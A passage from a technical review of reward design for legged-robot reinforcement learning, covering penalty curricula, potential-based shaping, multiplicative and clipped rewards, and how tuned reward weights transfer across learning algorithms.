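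*OmniH2O* (2024), which trains a humanoid to copy a person's movements, uses episode length instead. Its factor starts at 0.5 and can't exceed 1. The factor grows by 0.01 per cent at each update when the average episode lasts more than 120 steps, and shrinks by the same percentage when the average is below 40 steps. It needs at least 6,932 increases to reach 1.

The *OmniH2O* factor applies to any term whose current value is negative. For example, the air-time term is negative for short steps and positive for long ones, so at the start of training the factor halves the penalty for a short step but does not change the reward for a long one.

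Raising penalties as episodes get longer is risky for a robot that only has to follow speed commands. A robot that stands still never falls, so its episodes are long and the penalties would rise when they should stay low. Watanabe, Miki and colleagues (2025), who wanted Sony's robot dog aibo to walk quietly, used the tracking reward as the trigger in *Learning Quiet Walking for a Small Home Robot*. Standing still is less likely to set off this trigger. Once aibo's combined reward for following speed and turning commands passed 1.5, they multiplied the penalty on foot contact speed by five and doubled the penalties on joint acceleration and the body's angular acceleration.

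A schedule can also adjust the condition that ends an episode, rather than the weights. In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid to imitate athletic movements, including jumps. Early in training, it often failed and learned to stay on the ground, which avoided the penalties for bad landings. Their reward table has fixed weights, but they ended an episode when the robot strayed too far from the reference motion, and tightened that limit from 1.5 m to 0.3 m during training.

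Li and colleagues changed their limit for Cassie's jump in the opposite direction, from strict to loose, because they wanted to force the robot off the ground, whereas Gao and colleagues wanted the robot to learn to balance first. A robot can stay on the ground for more than one reason, and an engineer has to find out which one applies before choosing a schedule.

### Adjusting weights as the robot nears a limit

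All of these schedules change weights over many iterations. ROGER, a method that Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, propose, changes them within a single stride. The user sets a limit for each penalty term, such as 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of sideways tilt. The method then works out the weights from how close the robot is to its limits:

- Divide each estimated penalty by its limit and square the result.
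- Add up the squares, and cap the sum at 1. Call this D.
- Give the task reward a weight of 1 − D, and share D among the penalties in proportion to their squares.

Suppose the estimated roll is 0.10 radians and the estimated pitch is 0.06, each with a limit of 0.2. Dividing each estimate by its limit and squaring the result gives weights of 0.25 for roll and 0.09 for pitch, which leaves 0.66 for forward speed. If the roll increases to 0.18, its weight rises to 0.81 and the weight on speed drops to 0.10. The estimates allow for three standard deviations of variation across recent episodes, so the weights change before the robot reaches a limit.

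Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong tested this on a simulated 60 kg quadruped, the Unitree B1, with a reward for forward speed and penalties for roll and pitch. After 500 episodes the robot walked at 0.6 m/s. The best fixed weights from a grid search gave about 0.3 m/s, and so did CRPO, an existing method that trains only on the penalties whenever they exceed a tolerance. The paper describes this as a 50 per cent improvement, but an increase from 0.3 to 0.6 m/s is 100 per cent.

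ROGER's advantage was more in speed than in safety. It exceeded a limit once in 50,000 timesteps, compared with three times in 25,000 for the fixed weights and never in 25,000 for CRPO. A robot trained on speed alone also reached about 0.6 m/s, but it tilted by more than 30 degrees.

A real B1 then learned to walk from scratch in five trials of almost an hour each, without falling. It reached 0.1 m/s after about ten minutes and 0.3 m/s after about 40. The method is most useful here, because a 60 kg robot learning outside simulation must avoid a period of low penalties and frequent falls.

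The title's claim about tuning goes further than the evidence. ROGER replaces weights with limits, which are easier to choose because they have physical units. But the quadruped had only two penalties, and its controller was a rhythm generator that already produced smooth, regular movements. On a simulated one-legged hopper with an ordinary neural network trained by PPO, ROGER increased distance by 20 per cent and cut torque by 57 per cent compared with the default reward, but it couldn't rule out falls.

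The formula could also cause trouble with a typical walking reward. If ten penalties were each at a third of their limit, the squares would add up to 1.11, and the task weight would be zero even though the robot was well within every limit. The user would have to loosen the limits until the robot moved, which is much like tuning weights. Some terms also have no obvious limit. There's no natural threshold at which a motion becomes smooth enough, a point that *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani, 2026) makes about methods that replace penalties with constraints.

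### Whether a curriculum makes exact weights matter less

Freitag and colleagues tested this directly. They split the reward into a task part and a behaviour part, which penalises things like jerk and effort:

reward = (1 − w) × task + w × behaviour

The curriculum trains with w = 0 until the task reward levels off, then raises w to its target. The comparison runs use the target from the start. On four simulated robot-arm tasks with a target of 0.25, the curriculum increased the success rate from 62.1 to 97.6 per cent. At 0.5 it still did better than the comparison runs, although its success rate was lower than at 0.25. At 0.75, where behaviour counts three times as much as the task, both almost always failed.

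The curriculum widened the range of weights that worked, but that range still had a limit. The study tested only four values of w, with three random seeds per setting, so its results don't show exactly where the limit lies. It used SAC and a related algorithm, TD3, rather than PPO.

The evidence from legged robots is more limited. Aractingi and colleagues trained Solo12 with and without a curriculum, using three seeds each. Without it, learning was slower, results varied more between seeds, and the final reward was lower. The robots kept their penalties low but followed speed commands poorly. The same happened when the team kept the reward schedule but used rough ground from the start, so raising the penalties gradually wasn't enough alone. Watanabe and colleagues say that without a curriculum, aibo's training either failed to converge or produced a robot that didn't move.

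A curriculum doesn't always help. Freitag and colleagues cite a 2025 study of automated trucks by Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, who added reward terms in three stages and found the approach largely ineffective. In Freitag and colleagues' own tests, a curriculum helped most when the robot could learn the task but the behaviour terms hindered exploration. Delaying the penalties won't help if the robot can't learn the task even without them.

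Even where a curriculum makes training reliable, the final weights still determine how the robot moves. Aractingi and colleagues, whose method includes the curriculum, trained Solo12 with different weights on power loss:

| Weight on power loss | Power (W) | Speed error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7 | 0.079 |
| 1 | 13.7 | 0.092 |
| 3 | 11.0 | 0.141 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 0.198 |

They considered 3 to 4 an attractive range and reported that training broke down above 10. Almost any weight in this table produces a robot that walks, but far fewer keep the speed error below 0.1 m/s.

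A curriculum can also hide a bad set of weights. Suppose every penalty in the first example were 50 per cent higher. Walking at 1 m/s would then score −0.05, less than the 0.18 for standing still. But a robot that had learned to walk under low penalties might keep walking, because slowing to 0.75 m/s would lower its score to −0.28. Someone who copied only the final weights would probably get a robot that stands still, so a published table of weights is incomplete without the schedule.

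### Extra settings and a moving objective

A schedule for raising penalty weights has its own settings to choose. Hwangbo and colleagues' schedule has two, the starting value and the exponent. The schedule in *OmniH2O* has six: a starting value, a cap, two growth rates and two episode lengths. Watanabe and colleagues' schedule has a trigger and a second value for each of three weights.

These settings may not need very precise tuning. Freitag and colleagues tried switching to the full reward at different times on five tasks. Only the earliest switch, after 250,000 steps, did clearly worse than the others, and it still beat training on the full reward from the start. Raising w instantly worked nearly as well as raising it over 200,000 steps.

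It's less clear how well this carries over to PPO. Freitag and colleagues recalculate the rewards of stored experience whenever w changes. PPO has no such store, so only its networks carry anything over from the easy phase. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024) tested a similar two-stage method and found that the networks mattered most and that deleting the stored data made little difference. That would suggest the approach can work with PPO. But when Freitag and colleagues reset the networks and kept the data, training was unstable for a while and then reached a similar final performance. They ran that test on only two tasks with two seeds.

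A rising k also lowers the total reward for the same gait. In the first example, a robot walking steadily at 1 m/s scores 1.99 when k is 0.3 and 0.80 when k is 1. The network that predicts future reward has to keep adjusting, and an engineer watching the reward curve might think training has gone wrong.

The same mistake can occur when a training script selects the policy automatically. Many scripts save the policy with the highest total reward. If the penalty weights rise during training, that policy could be an early one with a rough gait. Rescoring the saved policies with the final weights, or ranking them by a task metric, avoids this.

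## How the form of a term changes its sensitivity to its weight: a humanoid sweep

A penalty curriculum makes exact weights matter less by changing them during training. Engineers can get a similar effect with fixed weights by changing the form of the reward terms. Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested one such change on a simulated running humanoid in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023). With this change, the robot learned only slightly faster, but it learned well over a much wider range of weights.

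### Rewarding improvement instead of posture

The robot was the MIT Humanoid, which has 18 joints. The team locked the arms and trained a policy to run with the ten leg joints. They first tuned a set of eight baseline terms: two for tracking speed and turning commands (weights 10 and 5), and six penalties for effort, jerky actions, falls and straining the joints or motors. They then kept those weights fixed and added three shaping terms, which guide learning but aren't part of the task:

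| Shaping term | What it encourages | Weight, ordinary form | Weight, potential-based form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | Upright torso | 5 | 1 |
| Height | Body 0.6 m above the ground | 2 | 1 |
| Joints | Symmetrical legs that don't twist inward or outward | 1 | 1 |

Each term uses exponential kernels to score the robot's current state. Call that score Φ. In the ordinary form, the robot collects Φ at every step. In the potential-based form, it collects only the change in Φ:

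F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

If a stooping robot straightens up and its orientation score rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the potential-based term adds a total of about 0.4 to the reward over the movement and almost nothing afterwards. The ordinary term adds 0.9 at every step for as long as the robot stays upright.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based terms leave the optimal policy unchanged. The reason is easiest to see by adding up three steps, with each step discounted as usual:

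(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Over T steps, the scores in the middle cancel and the discounted sum is γᵀΦ_T − Φ₀. With γ at 0.99, γᵀΦ_T is negligible after 1,000 steps, leaving −Φ₀, which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best whatever the weight. If an episode can end early, the designer has to set Φ to zero at the end, or a policy could gain by finishing in a good posture.

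The discounted sum of an ordinary term is Φ₀ + γΦ₁ + γ²Φ₂ + …, and nothing in it cancels. Suppose a fast, leaning run earns 9.5 per step from the baseline terms and has an average orientation score of 0.8, while a stiffer run earns 9.0 and scores 1.0. The stiffer run earns more total reward when the orientation weight exceeds 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

Ordinary penalties can also change when a robot acts. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) rewards a robot for being at a target at the end of the episode and penalises it before then, mostly while it walks. Discounting makes later penalties count less, so the policy learned to wait until the last moment and then sprint.

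### What the sweep found

Jeon and colleagues trained ten policies with the baseline terms alone, ten with the ordinary shaping terms added and ten with the potential-based versions added instead. Each run simulated 4,096 robots for 1,000 iterations and converged in about half an hour on one GPU. They compared runs by total baseline reward, excluding the shaping terms, and also watched the robots run.

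All three groups reached similar performance. The potential-based runs reached a slightly higher level slightly sooner and varied less, with a variance between runs of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for ordinary shaping and 2.03 for the baseline. The baseline policies ran with their legs turned inward, probably because this helped them avoid falls early in training, and they often fell in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping fixed this.

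The ordinary terms constrained posture more tightly than the potential-based ones. With the ordinary height term, the body averaged 0.596 m above the ground, against a target of 0.6 m. With the potential-based version, it averaged 0.639 m. The target was chosen by hand, so the looser constraint is probably an advantage.

The team added one shaping term at a time to the baseline and varied its weight from 0.1 to 10 times the tuned value. The baseline reward varied far less across these weights with potential-based terms than with ordinary ones. When an ordinary term's weight was high, the policy gave up baseline reward to satisfy that term. The orientation term reduced baseline reward the most, since a running body naturally banks and sways.

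The sweep varied one weight at a time, so it doesn't show what happens when several are wrong at once. It also doesn't show that reward weights in general become easy to choose, because the team had already tuned the eight baseline weights, which still define the task. If a designer actually wants low effort, a torque penalty should change the optimal policy, so converting it to potential-based form would defeat its purpose.

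### The discount factor and the control timestep

Using γ in the shaping formula, as the proof does, made training unstable, so Jeon and colleagues set it to 1 there and kept 0.99 for the learning algorithm. One difficulty with the original formula is that a perfectly upright robot, with Φ at 1, receives 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, at every step. In theory the reward for getting upright makes up for this, but a learning algorithm with poor estimates of future reward may not account for that reward properly.

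With γ set to 1 in the formula, the scores no longer cancel completely. The sum becomes −Φ₀ plus (1 − 0.99) × (Φ₁ + 0.99Φ₂ + 0.99²Φ₃ + …), which is the same as adding an ordinary term with one hundredth of the weight. The weight can therefore affect which policy is best, though only weakly if the software scales both forms alike. This may account for part of the wide usable range, since the term's influence can stay weak even when its weight is multiplied by ten.

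The team also warn that the control timestep implicitly scales potential-based terms. A robot that takes 0.2 seconds to raise its score from 0.5 to 0.9 gains about 0.02 per step at 100 steps a second and 0.04 at 50. The total is 0.4 either way, but software that multiplies every weight by the timestep would halve it whenever the control frequency doubled, just as it would halve a one-off penalty for falling. Anyone converting a term should check whether their software does this before copying a weight.

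### When potential-based shaping doesn't help

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, got a much less encouraging result on 29 simulated tasks, 20 of them two-handed manipulation. They used each benchmark's hand-engineered reward as the potential Φ, and their baseline was the bare task score, such as distance travelled, or 1 for success and 0 for failure. Potential-based shaping did no better than the bare score, and both did worse than training directly on the engineered reward.

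The two studies started from very different baseline rewards. The humanoid could already learn to run from its baseline, so shaping only had to refine the gait. In many of the 29 tasks, the baseline gave little guidance, and leaving the best policy unchanged is of little use if the robot can't find it.

Lee and colleagues propose automatically adjusting the balance between the engineered terms and the task score. They train one policy on the engineered terms alone and another on both, and raise the weight on the task score whenever the second policy does worse at the task than the first. They tested this with twelve graduate students' rewards for a robot arm opening a cabinet. With the top and bottom quarters of runs dropped, PPO averaged 0.44 on the students' rewards and the new method averaged 0.94, where 1 is PPO's performance with the benchmark's own reward. One student's reward resembled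 the benchmark's but had different weights, including 1 instead of 7.5 on the action penalty, which was enough to make PPO do worse than with the benchmark's.

### Multiplying by the penalties

Potential-based shaping changes individual terms. Other designs change how the terms combine. Ji, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator*, trained the quadruped Mini Cheetah with the reward

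r = r_pos × exp(0.2 × r_neg)

where r_pos is the sum of the positive terms and r_neg is the weighted sum of the penalties, a negative number. With no penalties the robot keeps the whole positive reward, and as they grow it keeps a smaller fraction. The product never falls below zero, so the robot can't improve its score by ending the episode early. The team still gave a reward of −10 when the body hit the ground.

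In *Walk These Ways*, Margolis and Agrawal (2022) used the same form for a Unitree Go1 because they were concerned that large penalties would make the robot abandon its task or end episodes early. They print the constant as 0.02, which looks wrong given their weights. The torque weight is 0.00002, so squared torques totalling 1,200 give a penalty of 0.024. Multiplying by 0.02 would remove only 0.05 per cent of the task reward, while dividing by 0.02 would remove a more believable 70 per cent. Anyone reusing the formula should check the code, since the constant scales every penalty weight.

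### Clipping the total at zero

A simpler way to avoid negative rewards is to clip negative totals to zero, as *SafeExplorer* does. *MuJoCo Playground* does the same for its walking robots. LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config* turns on a positive-rewards-only setting by default, so users may be clipping rewards without having chosen to.

Some designs keep more of the negative range. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Locomotion for Resource-Constrained Quadrupeds with Exteroceptive Sensing* (Plozza, Apostol and colleagues, 2025) multiplies negative totals by 0.25 to stop penalties from dominating the speed-tracking task. *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (2026) multiplies the total by a timestep of 0.02 seconds, then clips it to between −50 and 50. The limits apply only when the weighted sum goes beyond ±2,500, so ordinary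 bad steps keep their full penalty.

### Four behaviours under each formula

The table below uses invented penalties for a robot commanded to walk at 1 m/s. The task reward is 1.5 × exp(−e²/0.25), where e is the speed error. This error is 1.0 m/s for standing, 0.5 m/s for both rough walks and 0.1 m/s for the good walk. The product is the task reward times exp(−penalties).

| Behaviour | Task reward | Penalties | Sum | Product | Clipped sum | Negative sums × 0.25 |
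|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0 | −0.005 |
| Walks roughly | 0.55 | 0.90 | −0.35 | 0.22 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Walks less roughly | 0.55 | 0.70 | −0.15 | 0.27 | 0 | −0.04 |
| Walks well | 1.44 | 0.30 | 1.14 | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.14 |

The plain sum ranks standing still above both rough walks. It also gives all three a negative score, so the robot would get a higher total by falling early. Its advantage is that the learning algorithm receives the full benefit of walking less roughly, an extra 0.20 per step.

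With the product, rough walking beats standing still and every extra step adds reward. But going from rough to less rough walking now adds only 0.05, because a penalty matters in proportion to the task reward it reduces. A robot that stands still has almost no task reward to lose, so its penalties hardly count. They start to matter as it learns to walk, much like a penalty curriculum without a schedule. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) raises its penalties from zero during training and credits this with making the exact coefficients less important.

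The product's weakness is that when either factor is near zero, changes in the other barely affect the reward. If the penalties came to 5, the robot would keep less than 1 per cent of its task reward, and doubling that task reward from 0.5 to 1.0 would add only 0.003 to the total. Similarly, a robot that makes no progress on the task gets nearly zero however violently it moves. *Dynamic Policy Learning for Legged Robot with Simplified Model Pretraining* (2025) also multiplies two groups of reward components but adds 1 to the positive group, so the other group still counts when the positive one is zero.

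Clipping gives the first three behaviours the same score, so the learning algorithm gets no signal that a rough walk has become smoother until some steps reach a positive total. Scaling negative totals down keeps this signal but leaves a weak incentive to end the episode early.

Bohlinger and Peters clip the total of the other reward terms, then add a small bonus for staying upright. A robot whose total is clipped therefore still earns more upright than on the ground, but the bonus doesn't show which of two bad gaits is better. The bonus also grows from zero with their curriculum, so it doesn't help at the very start.

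Clipping can change which gait is best. For example, a gait that alternates between steps worth +0.4 and −1.0 averages −0.3, which is worse than a gait that earns a steady 0.1. Clipping negative totals to zero raises the uneven gait's average to +0.2, which is better than the steady one. Clipping therefore suits a robot that has occasional bad steps early in training better than one that still has many at the end. Logging the total before clipping would show how often it is negative.

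### Gradual changes and sudden switches

When a weight is raised, the robot often keeps walking and its behaviour changes gradually, as Solo12's did at power-loss weights up to 10. But at some point another behaviour may score higher, and the robot stops walking or changes gait.

The behaviours in the table show where such switches come from. Multiply all the penalty weights by the same number m and keep the behaviours fixed:

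| Comparison | Sum: standing wins when m exceeds | Product: standing wins when m exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still against rough walking | 0.61 | 3.4 |
| Standing still against walking well | 5.6 | 15.5 |

With the plain sum, walking well remains the best of these behaviours until m reaches 5.6. But rough walking scores lower than standing once m passes 0.61, which creates the same kind of local optimum as in the ANYmal example. Between those two values, the outcome may depend on whether random exploration gets the robot past the rough stage, so training runs with the same weights could end in either a good walk or standing still. The product raises both thresholds, so a designer can overestimate the penalties by more before the robot stops walking.

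Averaging over runs can make an abrupt switch look like a gradual change. If the robot walks at 1 m/s in three of five runs and stands still in the other two, the average speed is 0.6 m/s, which did not occur in any run. Plotting each run separately avoids this, and more runs are useful near a weight where the results start to spread out.

A switch in behavior can also leave the return almost unchanged. In *MPC-Injection*, Xing, Ree and Plancher (2026) trained a simulated two-legged walker and a Unitree Go2 on simple rewards for following speed commands. The walker learned to scoot with its torso dragging on the ground, and the Go2 vibrated its legs. Without changing the reward, the researchers then filled a quarter of the stored training data with movements from a conventional controller. The walker walked upright and the Go2 trotted in all five runs on each robot, with returns similar to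 before. A sweep that records only return could miss a change this large, though footstep timing would reveal it.

*Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* reports that a quadruped's speed tracking improved as a stability penalty was strengthened to −10, then became much worse at −12. The change seems abrupt, but it would take repeated runs on both sides of it to tell whether it was due to chance.

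Adding a new term can sometimes fix a switch in behavior. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), a robot trained with only an exponential speed-tracking reward stopped in front of stepping stones and balance beams to avoid falling, and never crossed them. *Light-Loco-Parkour* added a bonus for keeping forward speed within a band around the command, which gives the robot a reason to keep moving even when it can't match the commanded speed exactly.

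## Rewards fitted to one learning algorithm: the Hungry Thirsty experiments

Most of the experiments so far changed the weights or the form of the terms and kept the learning algorithm fixed. An engineer who switches from PPO to SAC but keeps the same weights does the opposite. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested whether a reward that works well with one algorithm also works with others. Of 24 practitioners they surveyed, 22 had refined their latest reward by trial and error, which can tailor a reward to the algorithm used during tuning.

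### A gridworld with four weights

The test task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a grid of 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 squares. Food lies in one corner and water in another, and walls block some paths. The agent has 200 steps, and on each one it can move, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent isn't thirsty, and it relieves hunger for one step. After drinking, the agent has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again on each step. A good agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty and walks back to the water.

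The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. The reward has four numbers, one for each state the agent can be in:

| State | Reward | Reward that copies the task metric |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | a | 0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | b | 0 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | c | 1 |
| Neither | d | 1 |

Each number works like a weight on a term that equals 1 in one state and 0 in the others. The algorithms in the study can learn from the plain version, (0, 0, 1, 1), but a penalty for hunger or a bonus for drinking often helps them learn faster.

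### What it means to overfit a reward

In supervised learning, a model overfits when it does well on its training data and badly on new data. Booth and colleagues apply the same idea to rewards. In place of data they have learning contexts, each made up of a task, an algorithm and its hyperparameters. A reward r₁ is overfit to a context D₁ if some other reward r₂ does worse in D₁ but better across a wider set of contexts, D:

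M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) and M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

Here M(r, D) is the average task metric of policies trained with reward r in contexts drawn from D.

This definition is easy to satisfy, since a single better all-round reward is enough. How much the ranking of rewards changes between contexts is what matters in practice.

### Changing the discount factor and learning rate

For the first experiments, the team gave each of the four numbers one of nine values between −1 and 1. They excluded rewards that obviously favoured staying at the water over eating, which left 5,196. For each reward, they trained ten agents per setting for 2,000 episodes each, using Q-learning, a simple algorithm that stores an estimated return for every action in every state. A reward's score was the task metric summed over all of training, so it was higher if agents learned the task quickly.

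To compare two settings, the team used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of reward pairs that the two settings rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. The table also includes a second experiment, which compared four algorithms on 107 rewards.

| Comparison | Rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
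| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

These correlations are very low. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that two settings produce the same order for about 53.5 per cent of pairs, only slightly more than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

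Part of the discount factor's effect is independent of how the agent learns. Changing γ changes which policy earns the most reward, so a reward function can describe the task correctly at one value and incorrectly at another. For example, the reward (−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5), which makes being hungry slightly worse when the agent has just drunk, scored about 99,000 at γ = 0.99 but only about 10,000 at γ = 0.5. If the food is five steps from the water, then at γ = 0.5 the extra penalty on the way there adds up to about 0.10, while the discounted value of all the eating that follows is at most 0.03. The best policy is therefore never to drink, which means never eating.

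Chance also affected the rankings. When the team retested the leading rewards with 1,000 runs each, the winner in one setting beat the top three from another in 16 of 18 comparisons. Both exceptions involved (−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5), the winner at γ = 0.99, which scored slightly higher than the original winner at γ = 0.5 and clearly higher than the one at γ = 0.8. Ten runs per reward were evidently too few to identify the best of 5,196, and such noise pushes the correlations towards zero.

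That reward also depends only on hunger, so it is the task metric, rescaled and shifted. A reward that stays close to the task may carry over better than the correlations suggest. But this one ranked first at a learning rate of 0.05, and at 0.25 it scored about 54,000, compared with 77,000 for the best reward at that rate.

### Changing the algorithm

The second experiment added three algorithms that use neural networks: PPO, A2C (a simpler relative of PPO) and DDQN (a neural-network version of Q-learning that reuses old data). Training one agent took 3 to 11 minutes, too long to test thousands of rewards, so the team used 107 rewards that experts had written by hand in the study described below. All 107 described the task correctly in its easier layouts. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes.

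The reward (−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1) scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. DDQN averaged 46 steps without hunger per episode, while A2C averaged one such step every 47 episodes. A2C may have failed because it settled on waiting at the water, which earns 0.2 per step (the reward's second value) without ever eating. A walking robot can similarly settle into standing still.

The size of that gap is partly luck, because the team picked this reward for its extreme difference. In 30 further runs, DDQN averaged about 28 steps per episode and A2C averaged 3, which is still a large and statistically significant difference.

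PPO and A2C agreed most, and both did best with the plain task metric, (0, 0, 1, 1). This isn't surprising, since they work in similar ways. The low correlations between the other pairs of algorithms are harder to interpret, because none was clearly different from zero and the selection had already removed the rewards that describe the task wrongly. Every algorithm would probably have ranked those rewards near the bottom, so leaving them in might have raised the correlations.

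### Thirty experts design a reward

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards for Hungry Thirsty. All had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Seventeen were PhD students and seven were advanced undergraduates, so these "experts" were mostly students. Each had about an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and hyperparameters, train at least three agents and submit the best combination. The designers of the ten best agents won a $10 bonus.

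To check the submissions, the team calculated the best policy for each reward directly, without relying on a learning algorithm. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 people, or 53 per cent, had submitted a reward that failed to describe the task in some layouts, though all of them knew that the layout would vary.

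Almost everyone added hints to the reward, although the plain task metric would have worked. Participants tried about four different rewards on average. To check whether they had abandoned a better one, the team took the 22 people who had tried several rewards and whose final choice was correct in the easy layouts, and retrained all of their rewards with standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. For 15 of the 22, an earlier reward beat the final one by at least 20,000 under at least one algorithm.

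One participant tried (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1), which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted (−5, 15, 5, 100), which scored 1,031. Dividing the second reward by 100 gives (−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1), which is close to the first. Much of the drop in score may therefore have come from the overall scale, which in theory doesn't change which policy is best.

The figure of 15 out of 22 probably overstates the problem. A gap of 20,000 over 5,000 episodes is only four steps per episode. Each person's earlier rewards were also compared with their final choice under three algorithms, so some would have beaten it by chance. And the team didn't retrain the rewards with the participants' own algorithms and settings, so the test doesn't show that the final reward was better in the context it was designed for, and some people may have chosen badly.

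### Ranking states instead of adding up reward

The team recorded what participants said as they worked and found a common cause of the incorrect rewards. Twenty-five of the 30 ranked the four states from best to worst and assigned rewards in that order. Such a ranking doesn't account for how long the agent can stay in each state, which matters because a learning algorithm maximises the total reward over time.

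One participant reasoned that having neither need was best, that relieving thirst was better than relieving hunger, and that having both needs was worst. The resulting reward was (−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1). Suppose the food is nine steps away and thirst returns after ten steps, which is the average. A round trip then earns:

- 9 steps to the food, not thirsty: 9 × 0.3 = 2.7
- 1 step of eating: 1.0
- 9 steps back, hungry and thirsty: 9 × (−1) = −9.0

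The total is −5.3. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns at least 3 over the same 19 steps, even if it gets thirsty twice. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever, although eating without thirst earns the most in a single step.

Only about 30 per cent of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them observed that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet submitted a reward function that gave that state 0.5.

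Robot rewards can have the same weakness, as when Cassie could keep collecting reward by standing still.

### Whether robot weights have to change with the algorithm

A gridworld whose reward has only four numbers is much simpler than a walking robot. The score also covers an entire fixed training run, so it penalises slow learning, while a robotics team mostly cares about the finished policy and can often train for longer. On the other hand, a robot's reward has many more weights that could become fitted to one algorithm.

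Sabatini and colleagues ran the most direct test of moving reward weights from PPO to SAC, training seven simulated legged robots with both algorithms and leaving the PPO rewards unchanged. SAC matched PPO's total reward on the quadrupeds and exceeded it on the two humanoids, but only after they modified SAC. They limited the policy's outputs to the range of the robot's joints and started training with smaller random movements. They also corrected how SAC treats episodes that end because time runs out, and made it add up five steps of real reward before relying on its own predictions.

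When its output limits are too wide, SAC makes erratic movements from the first iteration. Someone could easily blame the smoothness weight instead of the limits, as with ANYmal's inaccurate motor models.

The printed weights are identical, but the two algorithms didn't have quite the same objective. The discount factor was 0.97 for SAC and 0.99 for PPO, so later consequences had much less influence with SAC. At 50 steps a second, a fall one second away counts for 0.22 of its full penalty with SAC and 0.61 with PPO.

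Because SAC's high rewards on the G1 humanoid didn't always come with natural movement, Sabatini and colleagues suggest that the reward may need another look. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *FastTD3*, ran into the same problem on the G1 with a fast version of TD3, which reuses old data as SAC does. They tuned a second reward with stronger penalties and tried both rewards with both algorithms:

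| Algorithm | Reward tuned for PPO | Reward tuned for FastTD3 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Natural walk | Learns slowly and walks too slowly |
| FastTD3 | Abrupt arm movements | Smooth walk |

Each reward did better under its own algorithm, which fits Booth and colleagues' definition. This evidence is weaker than the gridworld evidence because it comes from one robot and two rewards and relies on how the gaits looked. But failures like these would stop a team from using a policy on hardware, and the total reward alone wouldn't have revealed them.

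The two papers suggest that reward weights tuned for PPO are a reasonable starting point for another algorithm. If training fails outright, the action limits and other settings are worth checking first. The penalties probably need retuning if the robot learns the task but moves badly.

A reward with fewer terms may need less tuning for each learning algorithm. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues used fewer than ten terms and aimed for nearly the same set across PPO, FastTD3 and a fast version of SAC, on two different humanoids. All three algorithms learned to follow speed commands, though PPO struggled when the simulator pushed the robot hard and often. A penalty curriculum also helped, so the results weren't due only to the small number of terms. The learning curves show only speed tracking, not whether the gaits were equally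 natural.

Software can remove one source of trouble, the reward's overall scale. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides every reward by a running measure of how large and variable the returns have been, so multiplying all the weights by 100 should make little difference to learning. The division can't correct the ratios between weights, because it divides every term by the same number.

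Testing several algorithms on one shared reward, as benchmarks often do, can't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the reward. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), a benchmark for imitating recorded human movement, trained the H1 humanoid with PPO, SAC and TD3 on the same reward, with 65 runs each. Average returns were about 1,530 for PPO, 1,260 for SAC and 1,080 for TD3, although episodes lasted about equally long. PPO may be better at this task, or the reward and shared settings may suit it.

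### Scoring a reward before training

Booth and colleagues recommend keeping two rewards. One defines the task and stays fixed, so that people can compare algorithms fairly. The other helps a particular algorithm learn, and engineers can search for it along with the algorithm's other hyperparameters.

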